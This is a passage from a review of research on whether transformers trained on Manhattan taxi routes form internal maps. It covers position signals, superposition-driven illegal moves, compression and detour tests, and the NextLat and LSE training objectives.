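When the researchers set the angle themselves and let the model make at most 12 legal moves, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction, again with a median error of 18°. The street layout explains little of this error, since the best possible 12-move routes have a median error of only 1°.

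Removing the compass cut the model's success rate from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, and from 100% to 68% for those 3 to 6 moves away. But at least 99.5% of its moves remained legal. Removing a random plane of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore depends on the compass mainly to choose among legal moves, and on the position signal to determine which moves are legal.

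Another feature direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Successful rides between places 10 to 25 moves apart were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest route, as might be expected from a model trained on random walks. Changing the activations along this direction reduced the ratio to 1.3, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. The model contained enough information to take fairly direct routes, even though its training had not rewarded them.

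### How the model loses its position

The model computes the taxi's current position largely from the position information it stored at earlier moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, Beckmann and colleagues erased that information from all earlier moves, and the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the last six positions intact, accuracy was 91.7%. An error in one position can therefore affect later ones, but older positions can also help correct it.

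Mistakes are possible because the feature directions overlap. A space with 1,600 dimensions can hold only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and the model needs more than 4,500. In practice, 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among these directions at layer 18. Researchers call this crowding superposition. An intersection's direction is typically about 48° from the closest other intersection's direction, so a signal for one also registers on the other at about two thirds of its strength.

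Beckmann and colleagues explain a typical illegal move as follows:

1. The taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data.
2. The signal for its true position weakens, while noise along other intersections' directions remains.
3. Because the directions overlap, one or more wrong intersections become strongly active.
4. The model chooses a move that is legal at a wrong intersection but illegal at the taxi's real position.

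The first step is consistent with where the failures occur. In rides between random pairs of places, 57.4% of the departures from the street network happen after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, although only 5.4% of positions fall in that range. The failure rate at these positions is about 24 times the rate elsewhere. In rides like the training data, such positions make up only 0.1% of the total.

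To study the weakening signal, the researchers kept 800 routes fixed and changed only the destination. In 86.5% of cases, the position signal was weaker when the destination was 30–69 moves away than when it was 1–5 moves away. The reason is unclear. Changing the destination also makes the route less probable, so distance may not be the only cause.

An experiment directly supports the link between a wrong intersection and an illegal move. In 400 error-free positions from late in rides, the researchers strengthened the signal for a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the highest strength, the model's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these moves was legal at the wrong intersection. Random edits of the same strength had this effect in 12% of cases, and strengthening the signal for the true intersection never did.

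### Types of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the activations just beforehand:

| Type | State of the activations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | A wrong intersection is most active, and its direction overlaps little with the true one | 28.7% |
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection is most active, and its direction overlaps more with the true one | 24.7% |
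| Silent slip | The true intersection is most active, but the move is legal at another active intersection | 23.9% |
| Give-up | A signal that promotes ending the ride is active | 16.2% |
| Unlucky draw | Illegal moves have a combined probability below 0.1%, but the model samples one anyway | 6.0% |

The remaining 0.5% fit none of these descriptions. In just over half the cases, a wrong intersection was the most active, as the explanation predicts.

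The evidence is weaker for silent slips. An illegal move counts as a silent slip if the true intersection is still the most active and at least one of the dozen or so most active wrong intersections allows the move. A random intersection allows it about 32% of the time, so a random dozen would include at least one that does about 99% of the time. Nearly any illegal move made while the true intersection was the most active would therefore count. It is more useful to know that the single most active wrong intersection allowed the move in 55% of silent slips, compared with the 32% expected by chance. Interference probably contributes, but these cases also resemble the chess errors in which a model makes an illegal move although a probe reads the board correctly.

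The explanation is also incomplete for the give-up cases. Suppressing the stopping signal barely changed the probability of an illegal move. Reducing unusually large activity elsewhere in the residual stream lowered that probability by 15 percentage points more than random edits did, but the researchers tried this on only 32 prefixes.

### Why many slips do no harm

The model can lose track of the taxi's location without making an illegal move. Suppose the taxi is at a corner with streets leading north and east, but the model confuses it with another corner with streets in the same directions. Any move that is legal at the wrong corner is also legal at the real one, so the ride continues and the model can still recover the correct location. In rides between random pairs, the wrong intersection was most active at 1.5% of positions, and the model recovered within five moves about two thirds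 of the time.

The arrangement of the feature directions makes these harmless confusions more likely. For 61% of intersections, the nearest direction belongs to an intersection with the same set of legal moves. A random arrangement would produce such a match less than 10% of the time, since no set of legal moves applies to more than 9.6% of intersections. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, after "affordances", the psychologists' term for the actions a situation allows.

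Vafa, Chang and colleagues treated a similar grouping in other models as a sign that next-token training merges different states. The random-walk results show that a model can group states by their legal moves and still distinguish them. The way Beckmann and colleagues' smaller model developed during training may explain how this happens. After 3,000 training updates, it represented the legal moves correctly for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were readable with at least 90% accuracy. After 300,000 updates, 99.6% were. The model learned to group intersections by their legal moves long before it learned to distinguish the intersections within a group, and much of the early grouping remained.

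### A new explanation for the failed tests

Vafa and colleagues describe a failed compression pair as a failure to recognise that two prefixes lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues checked this in 146 pairs, of which 94 failed. In all 146, including those that failed, both prefixes decoded to the correct shared intersection, so the model had the right position when the test began.

They argue that the errors arise later, as the model follows the continuations. The test uses 30 continuations, many of them long, and about 28% of the continuations in their larger sample left the street network. If the model loses its position while following a continuation from the first prefix, it may accept an illegal move. The noise differs after the second prefix, so the model may correctly reject the same move there, and the pair fails. When they moved the destination farther away, the compression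 score fell from 98% to 17%, but the starting position stayed readable in nearly every case.

To test this explanation, the researchers calculated the taxi's true position after each move and added the corresponding feature direction at layer 11. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and the share of rides between random pairs that stayed on the street network rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The researchers supplied only positions and left the model's parameters unchanged, so the model must already have had the street information needed for these gains.

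However, the repair prevented only about two thirds of the departures from the street network and about a third of the compression failures. The remaining failures may have other causes, but they don't show that the explanation is wrong, because a fixed addition at one layer is a crude correction and may leave much of the noise in place.

A comparison with another model suggests that lost positions don't cause most compression failures. The narrower random-walk model from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* had six passes through the data instead of one. On rides between random pairs, it loses its position about a third as often as the large model and stays on the street network 96.7% of the time. If lost positions were the main cause, it should score much higher on compression than the large model, but its score is also 52%.

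Legal moves with probabilities close to the acceptance threshold may explain some of this. The large model scores higher at lower thresholds, which is consistent with this explanation, though some of the gain could come from the model accepting more illegal moves after both prefixes.

The smaller model that Beckmann and colleagues trained also shows that a compression score can be misleadingly high. After 200 updates, just 1.8% of its rides stayed on the street network, but it scored 0.404, presumably because it made the same mistakes after both prefixes.

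### Detours and the reconstructed map

The detour test gave a similar result. With adversarial detours at a probability of 75% per step, Beckmann and colleagues raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9% by reinforcing the position signal, removing about a quarter of the failures. Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% for the same model under the same nominal conditions.

That gap is larger than the repair's effect, so the safest comparison is between Beckmann and colleagues' own scores with and without reinforcement. Chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for the gap, since the 2024 result has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Beckmann and colleagues say they used the original benchmark code. They also specify that detours never replace a move once the taxi is at its destination, a detail missing from the 2024 description.

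A forced wrong turn did not immediately weaken the position signal more than a move the model chose itself. The damage built up as repeated detours kept the taxi far from its destination and made its route less and less like the training data. In a larger run of 10,000 rides, 25.6% ended in an illegal move and 10.7% stopped at the wrong place. Clearing the noise or restoring the position signal lowered the probability of an illegal move in every failure category, while random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of that probability.

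The model losing track of its position could also explain the false streets in the reconstructed map, since the drawing algorithm adds a long false street when a model continues from the wrong place. A direct test would be to redraw the map from routes generated with the position signal reinforced and count the remaining false streets.

### The models trained on shortest routes

The case for a faithful map applies only to the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three Manhattan models:

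| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits work in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection identified by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
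| Median error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

The two models trained on shortest routes represent direction fairly well but intersections and streets poorly. This could explain why they do well on ordinary trips and fail after detours. A model can often reach its destination without a complete map by heading towards it along familiar stretches of road, but after an unexpected turn it has little information for finding a new route.

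Some of the difference may come from the method of reading positions. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe read the current intersection correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on averages. The model therefore contains much position information that the table's first row doesn't capture. But the probe did not reveal a position signal with more influence on the model's moves. Edits based on the probe changed the next move as intended in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for edits based on averages.

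The low scores for streets are also hard to interpret. Beckmann and colleagues trained similar probes to identify only the current intersection and tested them at intersections left out of training. Accuracy was 50% for the shortest-path model and 33% for the noisy one. If a probe can't locate the taxi, it can't predict where the next street leads, so the street scores may understate what these models have learned. Still, nothing in the measurements suggests that either model has an internal map as good as the random-walk model's.

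In an independent study, *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in much smaller worlds. They trained transformers on 4 × 4 grids whose places had new random names in every sequence. One model learned to continue random walks. Others received a walk through the grid and had to produce the shortest path between two places. Because the names changed, each model had to work out the layout from the current sequence, whereas the Manhattan models could store one fixed city in their parameters.

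By the middle layers of the random-walk model, the coordinates of each place had become readable, with an R² of about 0.93. In the last layers, places with the same available moves formed clusters, much like the intersections in Manhattan. Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the activations for all earlier direction tokens at different layers and asked the model to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. The model failed almost every time when they erased the activations in the early layers. Erasing them from layer 8 onwards had no effect, which suggests that the model had combined the directions into a position by then.

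The shortest-path models continued to depend on the direction tokens in every layer. One of them, trained on walks that visited every place exactly once, gave nearly identical representations to places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. Further training on random walks improved its performance on new grids but did not remove its dependence on the direction tokens.

These results support the view that random walks encourage a more map-like representation. They do not isolate the effect of the data, because the random-walk and shortest-path models also had different tasks. The grids are also much smaller than Manhattan, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained mechanistically why the shortest-path models fail.

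### Coherent behaviour and a coherent map

The disagreement over the random-walk model depends partly on what "coherent" describes. If coherence is a property of behaviour, the model fails because it accepts different continuations after prefixes that lead to the same state, and it sometimes accepts illegal moves. Finding accurate position signals inside the model can't change that result, because recovery is defined only by what the model accepts.

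If coherence is a property of an internal map, the model does much better. It has distinct representations of nearly all intersections, connects them by the right streets in most tests, and uses them to choose its moves. On this reading, a navigation error shows that the model misapplied its map, not that the map is wrong.

Vafa and colleagues made a claim about the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They used the map drawn from corrupted routes to argue that the model does not simply have the right map and make a few transcription errors. Since that control did not imitate losing track of position, Beckmann and colleagues have good grounds for rejecting the inference from the tangled drawing to a tangled internal map.

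Even so, a good map is harder to separate from poor use of it in a neural network than on paper, where the printed streets stay the same even if the reader gets lost. In the random-walk model, the intersection directions are part of the map, and their crowding helps cause the errors. One could reasonably describe this as a faithful map in an unreliable format. The reinforcement experiment favours separating the map from its use, since the same map worked better when the researchers supplied the position, but the remaining failures mean that the separation is incomplete.

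Most of the evidence for the map also comes from familiar conditions. The position readings use rides like those in training, and the editing test uses destinations one move away. Beckmann and colleagues chose the best layer for each measurement, which may slightly inflate the scores, but the gaps between the random-walk model and the other two are too large for this to explain. The paper is a recent preprint, so others have had little time to respond or repeat the analysis.

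How to improve the model depends on whether its wrong turns come from missing streets or from losing track of its position. A model with the wrong streets needs better information about those streets. If Beckmann and colleagues are right, the random-walk model mainly needs more training in tracking its position late in long rides to distant destinations, and they suggest adding more such rides to its training data.

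## Training methods that change the scores

Adding long rides to the training data can improve the random-walk model, and so can keeping the same rides but changing what the model has to predict. Two groups have tried changing the prediction task on the Manhattan data. Their results also test the measures, because if compression, resistance to detours and internal measures all reflect how well a model has learned the city, a training method that raises one should usually raise the others.

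### Predicting the model's own next state

A transformer has little reason to keep a tidy summary of a ride. Attention can go back to any earlier turn, so the activations at the latest position don't have to contain everything relevant. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* introduces a method, NextLat, that is meant to supply such a reason. Let hₜ be the final layer's activations after t tokens. During training, a small network p receives only hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and has to predict the activations that follow:

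ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

This network has the same job as the transition function δ of a DFA. After training, the transformer generates routes without it.

The training program minimises the sum of three errors:

L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL.

The first term in the loss is the ordinary next-token error. The second is the distance between the predicted and actual activations, and the third compares the token probabilities produced from the two. In the Manhattan experiments, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1, and the small network predicts eight states ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, along with the true tokens. A model could reduce the second term by making all its states alike, since identical states are easy to predict. The next-token error discourages this, and the program also treats the actual activations as a fixed target to help prevent it.

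Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. If hₜ recorded the route, the small network would have to carry that record through every later update, although it does not help predict any turn. The small network also could not use hₜ to predict a detail in hₜ₊₁ that attention had just fetched from far back in the sequence. The easiest states to predict contain only the position and the destination, which are the same for both taxis.

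This tends to happen, but the paper's theorem does not guarantee it. Under the theorem, if the token probabilities and the predicted states are both exactly right, hₜ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the prefix that helps predict later tokens. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. If hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict everything after it, then so is hₜ, because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token and, together with that token, gives hₜ₊₁. But a belief state may also contain a lot of irrelevant information. A complete list of the turns so far would satisfy the theorem, since the small network could add the latest turn to the list.

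A model can pass the compression test without belief states. A model trained on random walks would pass if its token probabilities were exactly right, whatever its activations looked like. Any benefit from the extra objective must therefore come from how it shapes imperfect models.

In one experiment, the small network learned a world's rules better than the transformer did. The world was a set of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and each token applied another rearrangement. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 tokens and tested them on sequences of 36. The transformers failed beyond 12 tokens with or without NextLat. The small network, running alone after the first token, was still more than 95% accurate at 36 tokens. The compression test would be worth running on the small network from the Manhattan experiment.

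### NextLat on the Manhattan map

The researchers trained four models, each with 48 narrow layers, for six passes through the random walks. Besides next-token training and NextLat, they tried two methods that predict up to eight further tokens. Multi-token prediction uses only the current activations, while joint multi-token prediction also uses the true tokens in between.

| Training method | Next-token test | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Success with detours |
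|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

The routes connect unfamiliar pairs of places, and random detours replace 75% of moves. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that the activations use. It is calculated from a large table of activations, whose singular values σᵢ measure how much the activations extend in each direction. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Activations spread evenly over 50 directions would have an effective rank of 50.

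NextLat is best or equal best in every column, but the other rows are more informative about the measures. Compared with next-token training, multi-token prediction raised the detour score by ten points without improving compression, while joint multi-token prediction halved the compression score and slightly improved the detour score. The theory doesn't explain this pattern. Joint prediction can produce belief states if the next nine tokens are enough to determine the rest of the future, but multi-token prediction has no such guarantee.

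The table gives no margins of error. The detour scores are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 test rides per model. If so, a ten-point gap would be only a little over two standard errors.

The rank is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it at different points in the network for different methods, and because a lower rank isn't always better. A model that gave every intersection the same activations would have a very low rank but no map. In the small next-token model that Beckmann and colleagues trained, position information spread across more dimensions as the model learned to tell intersections apart. The number of dimensions containing 90% of the variation among intersection directions grew from 1 after 50 updates to 204 after 300,000.

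### The same models on the original test

Beckmann and colleagues also tested the released NextLat model and its next-token counterpart, using the original 2024 code for compression and adversarial detours. The large random-walk model from 2024 is included for comparison:

| Measurement | Large, next-token | Small, next-token | Small, NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed in training | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |
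| Compression | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Rides that stay on the street network | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Positions where a wrong intersection is most active | 1.52% | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Recovery from such a slip within five moves | 67.8% | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| Next intersection identified by the street probes | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Next intersection in the top five when steering | 93.5% | 39.7% | 17.5% |

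NextLat's compression score is 0.556 here and 0.71 in its own paper. The models tested here are the released ones, so training can't explain the gap. The next-token model's score fell by a similar amount, from 0.65 to 0.523, which suggests that the tests differ.

The most likely cause is the distance to the destination. The NextLat paper used only pairs of places within 50 moves of each other, while the original test allows up to 100. The limit was reasonably meant to avoid penalising a model for poor long-range planning, but it also removes many of the cases in which these models fail most. Beckmann and colleagues checked the starting positions of 146 pairs in the large model, and 36% of the pairs passed. Excluding destinations more than 60 moves away would have raised the figure to 45%, and excluding those more than 40 moves away would have raised it to 65%. A limit of 50 could therefore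 easily add 15 points, though only running the small models under both limits would confirm this.

On the same test, with the same training data and number of passes, NextLat's advantage is 3.3 points, so the gap between its 0.71 and the score of about 0.5 from 2024 can't all be credited to the new objective. Beckmann and colleagues scored 1,936 pairs in one experiment on the large model. If they used as many here, 3.3 points is about two standard errors. The one-point difference on detours is well within chance.

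Training methods can also take different amounts of computing time for the same number of passes through the data. In the NextLat paper's tests on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, training with an eight-step horizon ran at 1.73 updates a second, compared with 3.09 for next-token training. If the Manhattan models behaved similarly, next-token training could have made about 1.8 times as many updates in the same time.

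The internal measures show larger changes, but not all of them are improvements for NextLat. The NextLat model loses track of the taxi's position less than half as often as the model trained on next-token prediction, but it recovers less often when it does. Multiplying each model's rate of losing the position by its rate of failing to recover gives a rough estimate that slips lasting more than five moves occur at about 0.05% of positions for both models. This may explain why their rides are about equally reliable.

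On streets, the probes identify the next intersection more often in the NextLat model, but the model does much worse on the steering test. Beckmann and colleagues prefer the probes partly because NextLat's objective should encourage a model to encode which intersection follows a move. That is plausible, but choosing the measure partly on that assumption makes the probe result weaker evidence that NextLat learned the streets better. The probes also measure something close to what NextLat trains directly, a next state that a simple function can predict from the current one. The gain shows that the information is easier to read, but not necessarily more useful to the model. Edits to the encoded position worked at slightly fewer intersections with NextLat than with next-token training (87.1% compared with 88.5%).

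### Multi-token prediction with an anchor

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) start from the risk that multi-token prediction may teach a model invented shortcuts, which they call structural hallucinations. For example, if the training data contain two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E, a model that also predicts two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a small linear model, this strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data.

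Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement or LSE, adds two errors to the multi-token objective. Let ĥₙ,ₖ be the activations from which the model predicts the token k steps ahead, and let E(u) be the list of numbers that represents the token u at the model's input. For each k from 2 up to the chosen horizon, the training program also minimises

0.1 × ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖² + 0.1 × ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − E(uₙ₊ₖ)‖².

The first term pulls the prediction towards the activations that the model reaches after reading the intervening tokens. The second pulls it towards the representation of the correct token. The layers that make these predictions never receive the intervening tokens, whereas NextLat's small network does. If several turns are possible, these layers can at best predict an average of the states that might follow. This matters less on shortest routes, where the next turn is usually clear.

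On two artificial networks of 100 places, LSE reduced the probability of illegal shortcuts compared with plain multi-token prediction, but next-token training had the lowest probability.

For Manhattan, Zhong and colleagues trained 12-layer models on the shortest-path data for 30 passes. The detours are random and replace 1% of moves. All figures except similarity are percentages:

| Measurement | Next-token | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 4 tokens, LSE | 8 tokens, LSE |
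|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| State probe | 92.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Compression precision | 10.8 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Distinction precision | 35.7 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| Distinction recall | 21.0 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 20.1 |
| Success with detours | 69.2 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 |

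Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the activations after two routes that lead to the same state. A value of 1 means the activations point in the same direction.

Zhong and colleagues define compression precision as the fraction of one prefix's continuations that the model also accepts after the other prefix in the pair. Vafa and colleagues give the pair a score of 0 if the model rejects even one continuation. If a model accepts 27 of 30 continuations, the pair scores 0.9 under the first definition and 0 under the second. The scores in this table therefore can't be compared directly with those from 2024 or with NextLat's.

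There are signs, however, that Zhong and colleagues actually ran the original test. Their next-token model scores 10.8%, almost the same as the 10% that Vafa and colleagues reported for shortest paths. The stated margin of error, 1.1 points, is also about as large as 1,000 trials can produce, and would normally be smaller if pairs could score between 0 and 1. Confirming this would require checking the code.

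Whichever definition applies, the gains are modest. Compared with next-token training, the eight-token LSE model scores 3.5 points higher on compression and 4.1 points higher on detours, each a difference of about two standard errors. It scores 7.2 points lower on distinction precision, about three and a half standard errors, so the best-supported change in the behavioural scores is a decline. Zhong and colleagues' claim that LSE preserves or even improves distinction precision holds only for the four-token version, and only against plain multi-token prediction.

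The similarity score rises from 0.69 to 0.85, much more than compression does. Activations after equivalent prefixes may have become more similar because the model now represents those prefixes as the same state, or because all its states have become more alike. A comparison with pairs of different states would separate these explanations, but the table has none for Manhattan. The drop in distinction precision makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

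### How far the measures agree

Of Beckmann and colleagues' five Manhattan models, the three trained on random walks score far higher than the two trained on shortest routes, both on compression and under detours. The two measures give different rankings among the random-walk models, where the small next-token model finishes 14 percentage points more of its rides under detours than the large one but has the same compression score.

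Their record of one model's training gives a similar picture:

| Updates | Legal moves exactly right | Compression | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 0.404 | 0% |
| 700 | 39% | 0.025 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 0.000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.081 | 29% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 0.329 | 60% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 0.484 | 77% |

Compression fell to zero while the model was learning which moves are legal at each intersection, then rose along with the detour score. A researcher who saw only the compression scores at 200 and 10,000 updates would conclude that training had made the model worse.

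A gain in compression is therefore hard to interpret without distinction scores. The NextLat comparison omits them, so some of its gain may come from treating different states as the same, though NextLat's higher share of valid routes makes this less likely. LSE's distinction scores are available, and they count against the method.

A better detour score is direct evidence that a model navigates better, but only for detours and distances similar to those tested. NextLat's ten-point advantage under random detours shrank to one point when the detours were adversarial and the trips were different. Internal measures can help explain such results, but they are weak evidence of improvement when the training objective rewards something close to what they measure.

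The new objectives may still be useful. NextLat did somewhat better than next-token training on both versions of the compression test, and it adds so little computation at inference that even a small gain makes it worth using. Its benefit for general language models is less clear. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2%. For Manhattan, changing the training routes has so far made a much larger difference than changing the objective.
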